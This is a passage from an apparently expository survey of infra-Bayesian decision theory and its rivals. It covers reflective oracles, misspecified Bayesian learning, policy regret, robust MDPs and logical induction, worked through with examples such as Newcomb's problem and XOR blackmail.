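The objection is correct about the arithmetic. In all three problems, DDT recommends the policy with the lowest loss among the entries where the built-in policy matches the agent's own. Anyone with the policy-dependent environment can calculate those entries without supracontributions. Replacing Nirvana with missing probability removes the infinite reward, and Appel thinks the device now follows naturally from the mathematics in its most elegant form. But the theory still treats a contradiction as the best possible result so that the worst case avoids contradictions.

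This choice has to match whether the agent assumes the worst case or the best. An agent that assumed the best case could also take one box in Newcomb's problem, provided that contradictions were infinitely bad. If they were infinitely bad for an agent that assumed the worst case, every policy would have an infinitely bad worst case, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. Kosoy chooses the worst-case version because it guarantees the agent a minimum expected reward whenever one of its learnable laws is true, and the best-case version has no comparable guarantee.

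The theorist supplies a description of how the predictor responds to each policy, not the recommendation itself, which changes with the facts. Suppose being an agent who refuses to pay raised the chance of termites in XOR blackmail from 1% to 1.2%. The highest expected loss from refusing would rise to 0.012, while the highest expected loss from paying would stay at 0.01099, so DDT would recommend paying.

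To cross out an entry in a table, the theorist has to compare two complete policies, including what they would do in situations that never arise. The supra-POMDP instead removes probability only when the agent takes an action that contradicts the built-in policy. This makes it a hypothesis about histories, so a learning agent can test it. It also means the construction can fail when the agent never gets a chance to contradict a false prediction.

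### Whether DDT is evidential decision theory in disguise

A second objection is that DDT is really evidential decision theory (EDT). In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that assigns zero probability to a wrong prediction would also compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and take one box. Supporters of infra-Bayesianism accept that the two theories agree exactly in this problem.

The formulas for EDT and DDT are also similar. EDT evaluates a policy by dividing the joint probability of each outcome and the policy by the probability of the policy. DDT keeps only the outcomes compatible with the policy, but does not divide. It takes the highest result over a set that includes a separate distribution for each policy, so the agent does not need a credence about which policy it will follow. Even if the agent is certain to take both boxes, DDT assigns a loss of 0 to taking one box, whereas EDT would have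 to divide by zero.

The theories disagree once the agent has observed something. Suppose the letter arrives in XOR blackmail, and the agent conditions each branch on it separately. Paying then has a loss of 0.001 in the branch that assumes the agent pays, and refusing has a loss of 1 in the branch that assumes it refuses. The other two combinations are contradictions and have a loss of 0. The agent would therefore pay, for the same reason as an EDT agent.

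The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by using a scale and an offset. Here, the scale is the probability of the letter, and the offset is the loss expected from cases where no letter comes.

| Built-in policy | Scale | Offset | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.01 × 1 + 0 = 0.01 |

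The highest losses are still 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses after receiving the letter. In counterfactual mugging, DDT still counts the $10,000 on tails after the coin has landed heads, so it pays, whereas EDT refuses.

The objection still holds in a more careful form, because an evidential decision theorist could choose a complete policy before observing anything and then keep to it. In the blackmail problem, the expected loss is 0.01099 given a policy of paying and 0.01 given a policy of refusing. In counterfactual mugging, it would be 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing. This version of EDT agrees with DDT on all three problems, so the examples alone do not favour DDT over it.

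Like EDT, DDT relies on correlation. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with a payoff of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Its belief comes from two distributions, one that assigns probability 1 to both cooperating and one that assigns probability 1 to both defecting. If the loss is (3 − payoff) ÷ 3, the highest expected loss is 1/3 for cooperating and 2/3 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. The belief specifies that the two moves always match, but not why they match.

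The same reliance could mislead the agent in the smoking case. If the agent's belief linked smoking to a 20% chance of cancer and abstaining to a 2% chance, DDT would recommend abstaining. That belief would be false, since changing the policy would not change who has the gene. DDT cannot detect the error and relies on the agent having learned a true law, in which the policy does not affect the risk.

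### Beliefs without logical counterfactuals

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent would handle both cases by asking what depends on the output of its decision procedure. Answering that question requires logical counterfactuals, and FDT has no general method for them. Kosoy's main argument for DDT is that a DDT agent does not have to answer that question.

FDT requires a list of distributions over outcomes, each labelled with the policy that would produce it if the procedure chose that policy. DDT requires only the belief, which has no labels. In XOR blackmail, one distribution in the belief includes outcomes where the agent receives the letter and pays, and the other includes outcomes where it receives the letter and refuses. The actions in these outcomes show which policy each distribution belongs to, so multiplying by C can separate the two. The agent never has to suppose that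 its program returned something other than what it does return.

A critic could point out that the three calculations began with a policy-dependent environment, which is a labelled list. The labels helped a theorist write down the belief, but an agent could reach the same belief by learning which combinations of actions and observations occur, without first working out what would follow from an impossible output. For example, if an agent that refuses often got a letter and then found its house sound, it would have evidence that this description of the blackmailer is wrong.

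Kosoy recognizes that it is odd to judge DDT by how often it agrees with FDT while holding that FDT is not well defined. She therefore proposes another test: whether an agent would gain by binding itself in advance. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that expects to take both boxes would pay up to $999,000 to be forced to take one. An EDT agent that expects to pay the blackmailer would pay up to $990 to be forced to refuse. A DDT agent would gain nothing in either case, because it already follows the policy it would bind itself to. Kosoy states a general result for an idealized version of DDT, for problems where changing a policy only in situations of probability zero has no effect.

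Kosoy's reply to the charge that Nirvana is artificial also concerns learning. CDT and EDT assume that the agent already knows how its world works, in whatever form each theory needs, but Kosoy thinks the important question is whether an agent can learn from experience to act well. If a learnable class of laws includes the one for XOR blackmail, an agent with low regret on that law must eventually refuse in nearly every round, because paying has a higher guaranteed loss.

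This shows what a successful learner would do, but does not provide an efficient one. When Kosoy gave this reply, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for supra-POMDPs, although she expected one to exist. An agent could try every policy and keep the best, but that would ignore the structure the law describes. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy have since extended what they call the most general known theory of regret bounds from single distributions to credal sets, though their bounds are not quite as tight.

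## Enlarging the hypothesis class until it contains the truth

In infra-Bayesianism, an agent's exact hypotheses may all be false. A rival approach is to keep ordinary Bayesian reasoning and look for a class of hypotheses rich enough to include the truth, even when the environment contains other agents who are reasoning about the agent itself.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same game, each with a prior over the policies the others might follow. A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every prior has a grain of truth and every player maximizes expected reward, the players learn to predict one another. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, so that eventually no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing policy alone.

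The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, even though any positive probability will do, because the other players are also choosing best replies to their beliefs. A suitable class therefore has to contain the best replies to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class that does. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever, and each policy in the class cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. A player who expects an opponent of this kind does best by cooperating until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defecting first, which is also a policy in the class. If the class also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, some best replies fall outside it.

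*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing policies one at a time does not solve the problem. If the second player adds the first player's best reply to its hypothesis class, its own beliefs change, and its best reply may then become a policy that the first player has not considered, and so on.

### Why the best reply escapes

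In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher gives a positive weight to every policy in some class, combines their forecasts, and shows the side with the higher combined probability, or heads if the two are equally likely. An opponent who can calculate the matcher's choice shows the other side and wins every round.

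The opponent's policy cannot be in the matcher's class. In each round, the matcher assigned a probability of at most 1/2 to the side the opponent showed, so it assigned a probability of at most (1/2)ⁿ to the opponent's first n moves. If the opponent's policy were in the class with weight w, this probability could never fall below w, because that policy predicts every move correctly. For a weight of 1/1,000, the contradiction appears after ten rounds, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024.

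If a program can compute the matcher's forecasts, another program can compute the opponent's replies, so the hypothesis class is missing a computable policy. If the class contains every computable policy, both the opponent's policy and the matcher's forecasts must be uncomputable. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, has the same defect. Its hypothesis class includes a very wide range of environments that programs can approximate, but not an environment containing another AIXI agent.

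John Nachbar proved a more general obstacle in 1997 and 2005. For games like matching pennies, no class of policies can have all of these properties:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- Simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another policy in the class.
- For every policy that randomizes, the class has a deterministic substitute, which only takes actions that the randomizing policy takes with at least some fixed probability.
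- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Matching pennies shows why it is hard for players to both predict each other and reply well. A player who can predict a deterministic opponent wins every round, so the opponent's policy is far from a best reply. The players can do both only if they randomize.

### Oracles that may answer at random

In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult, and it may answer questions that no program could answer alone. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

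Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is below 1/2, then 1 − r is above 1/2, so the oracle must always answer yes, which contradicts r being below 1/2. If r is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, which is also a contradiction. This leaves r = 1/2, where the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random.

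Some programs never produce an output. The oracle assigns their leftover probability to the outputs 0 or 1, so every program gives a complete probability distribution, whereas the infra-Bayesian account of a predictor leaves that probability missing. An agent can then list all the environments computable by programs with this oracle and combine them into one Bayesian mixture.

Leike and colleagues prove that this mixture belongs to the class it combines. They also prove that a program with the oracle can follow a best policy for the mixture. To choose between two actions whose values are V(a) and V(b), on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

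(V(a) − V(b) + 1) ÷ 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent chooses a. If the values are equal, the oracle may choose at random. Since programs with the oracle can compute these agents, the class includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents with the same class.

The oracle gets around both of Kosoy's arguments that an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. The first is that the agent could look up its own forecast and do the opposite, but an agent that tries this with the oracle gets a random answer. The second is that running the agent takes more computation than running any one of its hypotheses, but a hypothesis can query the oracle for the agent's action instead of running the agent. Both replies need the oracle, which no real computer has.

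*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the class avoids Nachbar's result because it contains randomizing policies with no deterministic substitute. One such policy goes through a list of all programs. In round t, it queries the oracle for the action program t would take and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy is somewhere on the list, so in at least one round it takes an action that this policy never takes.

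Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another difficulty in 2001. If nature adds a tiny random amount to every reward, two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players in matching pennies have no reason to randomize and cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class excludes such arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. This answers the objection within their model, but it makes the result rely on exact ties, which would be fragile in any approximation.

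### What agents with a shared oracle learn

In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion followed immediately for agents that share a reflective oracle and know which game they are repeating. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, say the earlier paper did not fully prove this, and supply a proof. They also show that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads and tails about equally often, although nothing requires them to randomize.

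A Bayesian agent that does not know the game can fail to find its best strategy even with a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives the true environment positive probability. Leike and colleagues give an example from matching pennies in which the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the opponent always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. It would win all of them by always showing heads, and the opponent would win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each player's prior makes it nearly certain that departing from its habit leads to zero reward forever, so neither departs from it, and neither collects the evidence that would favour the true environment.

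*Thompson sampling* avoids this by making the agent explore. The agent picks an environment at random, according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then picks again. Leike and colleagues show that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1, even if they don't know the game at the start. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

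This standard compares the agent only with what is still achievable. If an agent goes through the wrong one of two doors and can never return, it counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could now earn it more. Exploration therefore removes the dependence on the prior but risks mistakes that the agent cannot undo.

### Predictors and copies

An agent with accurate forecasts still needs a rule for using them. In the models of Leike and colleagues, the agent's action is an input to the environment, and the agent revises its beliefs about the environment only when it makes an observation. It therefore treats its action as an intervention, as in causal decision theory.

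Suppose Newcomb's predictor uses the oracle to find out whether the agent's program will take one box. For any particular agent, the prediction is fixed, so the agent faces an ordinary environment with its own policy built in. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever policy is built in, so an agent that knows how the predictor works takes both and receives $1,000. For the same reason, it defects in a single prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

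Infra-Bayesian agents use the same built-in policies but exclude cases where the agent contradicts them. The oracle makes the agent's forecast of its own situation correct without excluding those cases from the comparison.

An agent that does not know how the predictor works may choose differently, because its hypothesis class also includes the environment in which a clerk fills the box after seeing the choice. Suppose the agent has credence c in the clerk and otherwise believes that the contents are fixed. Taking one box pays $999,000 more if there is a clerk and $1,000 less if there is not, so the agent takes one box if c is above 0.001. The agent still treats its action as an intervention, but it is unsure what the action causes. Its prior therefore affects whether it takes one box, even though the class contains the truth.

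Wyeth and colleagues also use a reflective oracle to complete Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. Self-AIXI treats its current action as evidence about what it will do next, but not as evidence about what a copy of it will do, because it keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment.

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their *embedded* agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. An agent considering an action treats it as evidence about which universe it is in, as in evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues choose this approach partly because it allows new forms of cooperation, and partly because current foundation models also estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

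Like an evidential decision theorist, an embedded agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it also cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the two moves match with probability m, whichever move the agent chooses, the expected payoff is 2m for cooperating and 3 − 2m for defecting, so the agent cooperates if m is above 0.75.

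An agent's preference for simple hypotheses can lead it to expect similar agents to behave alike. A universe in which two players run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run unrelated programs, because the description needs to specify only one program. A prior that favours short descriptions gives the first universe more weight, so an agent with that prior might expect its copy to make the same move, even without a theory of logical counterfactuals.

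Embedded agents also inherit evidential decision theory's mistakes, so they pay in XOR blackmail and refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Both mistakes arise because the agent chooses each action after updating on what it has seen, not because its probabilities are false. Meulemans and colleagues mention a version of evidential decision theory that evaluates policies, but set it aside because it is hard to formalize for sequences of decisions.

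The agent's mixture must give every possible history a positive probability so that the value of every action is defined. Including one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this. But the convergence theorem only covers predictions along the history that actually occurs, so an agent that always defects may continue to believe that its copy would defect even if the agent cooperated. Without further conditions, the agents are only guaranteed to approach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to a best reply given its own beliefs.

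### Learning part of a sequence

Kosoy and Appel introduced sets of distributions partly so that an agent could learn a rule about the even bits of a sequence without modelling the odd ones. For example, every even bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits may come from any source, including an opponent. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a single distribution can also learn such a rule without modelling the odd bits. The distribution is a mixture of all hypotheses that programs with a reflective oracle can compute, with more weight on those with short descriptions.

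Kusum compares the mixture with a hypothesis that follows the rule at even positions and copies the mixture's forecasts at odd ones. This hypothesis is in the class because programs can query the oracle for those forecasts. If it takes k bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the mixture assigns any sequence at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability the hypothesis assigns it. Their forecasts differ only at even positions, so the mixture can give the correct bit at an even position a probability of 1/2 or less at most k times, however long the sequence continues.

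A similar result covers rules that give only a range, such as a chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.45. If every bit obeys the rule, the mixture's forecasts almost surely approach the permitted range. These results weaken the argument that an agent needs credal sets to learn partial regularities, but they only concern prediction. An agent whose reward depends on the odd bits would still act on the mixture's probabilities for them, which could be badly wrong. The worst-case decision rule, by contrast, guarantees a minimum expected reward whenever the regularity holds.

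### What the larger class costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of provisional answers that approach the correct ones. The program generally cannot compute how close its current answers are. It builds the oracle by answering more and more questions with increasing precision, and backtracks whenever its answers become inconsistent. An agent that stops the program after a million steps has no bound on the remaining error, so the convergence theorems do not apply to its decisions.

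The agents also need the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ in how they break ties and complete the output of programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share one, though they suggest this might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Meulemans and colleagues instead propose a universal predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult, and they prove that it exists.

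An agent whose hypothesis class contains the truth gets precise probabilities and does not have to plan for the worst case. But the reflective-oracle results do not show that any agent running on a real computer has such a class.

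## Acting well without any true hypothesis

An agent without an oracle can still update by Bayes' rule over a class in which every hypothesis is false. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states Berk's 1966 theorem for independent observations from one distribution. The agent's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the truth. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the hypothesis's probability, averaged over what actually happens. Beliefs settle on a single hypothesis if the closest one is unique, a condition that *The Bayesian Way* (2025) makes explicit.

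Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.25 or that it is 0.75, starting with equal credence in each. Every head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and every tail divides them by three. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The divergence is 0.054 for the 0.75 hypothesis and 0.274 for the 0.25 hypothesis. The difference, 0.22, is the average increase in the log odds per toss.

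The closest hypothesis is not always the best one to act on. If someone offers this agent a $70 ticket that pays $100 on heads, the agent will buy it, because it values the ticket at $75. The ticket's expected value is $60, so the agent loses an average of $10 per ticket. An agent that believed the more distant hypothesis, 0.25, would have refused and lost nothing.

If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. The odds are still 3 to the power of heads minus tails, and that difference reaches values further and further from zero but keeps returning to it. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96% chance that the agent is more than 99.8% sure of one hypothesis, but if the tossing continues forever, it will change its mind infinitely often. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the same example with 0.2 and 0.8. It also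 reports a worse case, due to Grünwald and Langford, in which the agent has so many bad hypotheses that it always believes one of them, though not always the same one.

Autzen argues in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* that such cases reveal an unattractive feature of Bayesian scientific inference. A Bayesian can reply that the agent should have considered the hypothesis that the coin is fair. That works for coins, but not when the true hypothesis is too large for the agent to write down.

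Berk's theorem also assumes that the agent's actions do not affect the data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends it to agents whose actions do. Which hypothesis is closest then depends on how often the agent has taken each action, and the agent's beliefs and behaviour may never settle. Consider a repeated version of Death in Damascus in which Death fines the man instead of killing him. The man thinks that Death is in Aleppo with a fixed probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, wherever he goes. He starts with even odds and goes to Aleppo, where he finds Death. The odds are now 3 to 1 for 0.75, so he goes to Damascus, finds Death there too, and returns to even odds. He can alternate like this forever and be fined every time, even though he always expects at least an even chance of escaping the fine.

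### Regret against a fixed sequence

Adversarial online learning needs no hypothesis about where the data come from. In each round, a learner chooses one of k actions and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. It usually chooses at random, with probabilities it adjusts over time. The losses may follow any sequence, including one designed to hurt the learner. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action over the same rounds.

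*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) quotes a regret bound of √(7Tk log k) over T rounds for the EXP3 algorithm with k actions. With two actions, the average regret per round is at most about 0.031 after 10,000 rounds and 0.003 after a million. The bound holds for every sequence of losses, so it does not depend on having a true hypothesis.

In Newcomb's problem, however, this definition of regret uses the same counterfactual as causal decision theory: what the other choice would have paid with the contents of the boxes held fixed. An agent that takes one box every time finds $1,000,000 every time, but taking both would have paid $1,001,000, so its regret is $1,000 a round. An agent that always takes both and always finds the second box empty has no regret. A learner whose average regret approaches zero must therefore eventually take both boxes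 in nearly every round. With these stakes, though, EXP3's bound does not rule out constant one-boxing until about 10 million rounds have passed.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, analyze a variant in which the predictor knows only the probability p that the agent takes one box. Taking one box gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and taking both gives p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is therefore 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4, and its regret is p²/4.

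| Probability of taking one box | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret rise together, so the policy with the least regret is also the one with the least reward.

### Counting the opponent's reaction

Arora and colleagues trace the trouble to opponents that adapt. They write the loss in round t as a function fₜ of all the learner's actions so far, x₁, …, xₜ. Ordinary regret against a constant action y adds up

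fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

over all rounds. The second term describes an odd situation, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual past while the learner has secretly been playing y. *Policy regret* instead adds up

fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y, y),

so the comparison includes how the opponent would have reacted to y from the start.

Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the second box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. Always taking both boxes earns $1,000 a round and always taking one earns $1,000,000, so always taking both has a policy regret of $999,000 a round and always taking one has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. In this example it does not, because always taking one box still has an ordinary regret of $1,000 a round.

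No learner can keep its policy regret low against every opponent. To prove this, Arora and colleagues consider an opponent that imposes a loss of 1 in every round after the first if the learner's first action was y, and no loss otherwise. When there are two actions, the learner must choose one of them first with probability at least 1/2. If y is that action, the learner's expected loss is at least half the maximum possible, while an agent that always took the other action would lose nothing. The learner's ordinary regret is still zero, because from the second round on all its actions have the same loss. This is the same kind of trap as the two doors that close behind an infra-Bayesian agent.

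Another of their opponents runs its own copy of EXP3 on the learner's results and sets each action's loss to the copy's probability of choosing that action next. With two actions, the learner ends up choosing each half the time and losing 0.5 a round. A player that stuck to one action would soon lose almost nothing, because the opponent's copy would shift nearly all its probability to the other action.

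Low policy regret is possible if the opponent reacts only to the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than m, then gives an ordinary algorithm the block's average loss as the loss for a single round. Most of the losses in each block are those the learner would get by always taking that action. For EXP3 with two actions, a million rounds and m = 1, the upper bound on average policy regret is lowest, at about 0.040, with blocks of about 74 rounds. Against the predictor that goes by the previous round, with losses rescaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 1, this learner would average at least $959,000 a round.

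Policy regret still treats the opponent's behaviour as a response to the learner's past actions, so it covers a predictor who relies on the agent's recent record. It does not cover the predictor in counterfactual mugging, who responds on tails to what the agent would have done on heads, because the agent's past actions may not include that information.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning also has worst-case methods. A *robust* Markov decision process gives each state and action a set of possible probability distributions over the next state, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published early papers on the idea in 2005.

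For example, a factory can run a machine fast, earning 10 a day, or slowly, earning 6. The daily chance of a permanent breakdown is between 0.1 and 0.4 at the fast speed and between 0.05 and 0.1 at the slow one. If tomorrow's earnings count 0.9 times as much as today's, the guaranteed values are

- fast: 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 21.7
- slow: 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 31.6.

The robust policy runs the machine slowly. This is a mistake if the true chance of a breakdown at the fast speed is 0.1, because running it fast would have been worth 52.6.

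An infra-Bayesian law built from a set of environments is similar, but it can link what happens in different branches. In the standard robust models, the worst case can be chosen separately in each state. In the coin example, act a after heads yields 1 in environment μ₁ and 0 in μ₂, act b after heads yields 0.4 in both, and tails yields 0 in μ₁ and 1 in μ₂. When evaluating a, a robust agent would allow for getting 0 after both heads and tails, although this is not the case in either environment. Its guaranteed value would be 0 for a and 0.2 for b, so it would choose b. The infra-Bayesian agent's offset preserves the link between the two branches, so it chooses a, which guarantees 0.5.

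Robust and infra-Bayesian agents also differ in how they handle predictors. Aryal and colleagues note that robust models typically assume that the possible transition rules do not depend on the agent's policy. A robust agent therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian agent would do the same if its law did not exclude the cases where the agent's action contradicts the prediction.

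A robust model also starts with a fixed set, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can learn which of several sets to rely on. Aryal and colleagues' program can combine hypotheses with or without weights. Suppose a ticket pays $1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 under one hypothesis, and between 0.5 and 0.9 under another. With equal weights, the ticket is worth at least 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 cents. Without weights, the agent takes the worst case over both sets and values the ticket at 20 cents. When there are weights, experience can shift them towards the better hypothesis.

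Someone still has to supply the credal sets, and *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) builds them from several bodies of training data that may come from different sources. One of its methods allows each estimated distribution to be partly wrong. If a coin's estimated chance of heads is 0.5, and up to 10% of the probability could come from any other distribution, the chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55. A second body of data with an estimate of 0.3 gives a range from 0.27 to 0.37, and the smallest convex set containing both ranges runs from 0.27 to 0.55. The paper's error bounds assume that this set contains the distribution of the new data. That assumption is much easier to satisfy than the assumption that a single hypothesis is true, but it still requires the truth to lie inside a set the learner specified.

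### Logical induction

Even an agent with a true hypothesis may be unable to work out what follows from it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who has not computed the digit should assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7.

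"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner announces prices and must buy and sell at them, while a theorem prover slowly settles which statements are true. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose about a tenth of the digits of a number are 7s, but the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "the nth digit is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader could sell a share in each and make about 10 cents per share on average. A logical inductor's prices for distant digits must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts those digits better.

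*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that meets this standard. The program combines more and more traders into a single large one, and each day it sets prices at which that combined trader would make no trades. The resulting probabilities converge, and in the limit they are logically consistent.

adamShimi counts logical induction as a method for nonrealizable settings, because its guarantee does not mention a true distribution. He also describes how Kosoy extended the approach in an earlier paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, where the forecaster learns any efficiently computable property that the truth satisfies. Infra-Bayesianism took over this use of partial descriptions. But both guarantees concern the quality of predictions, and an agent also needs to choose.

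An agent can choose badly if it picks the action with the highest predicted reward, conditional on taking that action. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with showing why. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and a rich trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The bet lowers the price that the agent uses to predict its reward from taking the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The bet applied only if the agent took the $10, so it is called off. The trader loses no money and can make the same bet tomorrow.

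Occasional random choices would expose this trader, but they create a new problem in Newcomb's game. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the agent's credence that it will take one box, and the agent picks the other option at random 1% of the time. While the agent usually takes one box, the box is full 99% of the time, so one-boxing earns $990,000 on average and two-boxing earns $991,000. The agent learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and switches. The random choices misled it because the predictor could not foresee them. After the switch, the box is full only 1% of the time, and the agent earns about $11,000 a round.

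### Testing what hypotheses promise

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid estimating the reward of an action the agent does not take. In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. The agent also chooses an option and estimates its own reward. They call it a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it satisfies two conditions:

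- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between the promises and the rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

In a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one hypothesis recommends taking one box and predicts a reward of $1,000,000. The prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least $1,000,000, and its average reward must match, which requires taking one box in nearly every round. Another hypothesis recommends taking both boxes and predicts $1,001,000. Each test pays only $1,000, a million less than predicted, so the agent may go on rejecting it. The agent never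 has to know what the boxes would have held if it had chosen differently.

More generally, if some option always pays at least L when the agent takes it, and the agent can efficiently identify that option and compute L, the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. A similar theorem covers random payoffs with a known average. The agent therefore averages at least $990,000 in the long run against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, independently in each round.

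To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The winner chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/n in round n for the first on the list. If that first hypothesis recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, it loses nearly all its money whenever it wins. It must then save its allowance until the total number of rounds has grown by a factor of about 2.7 before it can outbid the one-boxing hypothesis again. The agent therefore tests the two-boxing hypothesis infinitely often but more and more rarely.

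The theory also gives sensible advice where low regret is impossible. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that takes the sure 0.5 has an ordinary regret of 0.5 every round. A boundedly rational inductive agent still learns to take the sure 0.5, because the other option pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it, so no hypothesis that recommends it can correctly predict a higher reward. Online learners avoid the regret by randomizing, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not want a theory of rationality to depend on randomness that the environment cannot predict.

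The guarantee is weaker against other learners. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, two such agents can learn to cooperate. They can keep cooperating despite the hypothesis "defect and get 3" if each agent tests it only in rounds when the other also defects, because the tester then gets 1 instead of 3. But the same freedom in choosing tests permits many worse results, and the theory guarantees each agent only 1 per round, which it could get by defecting.

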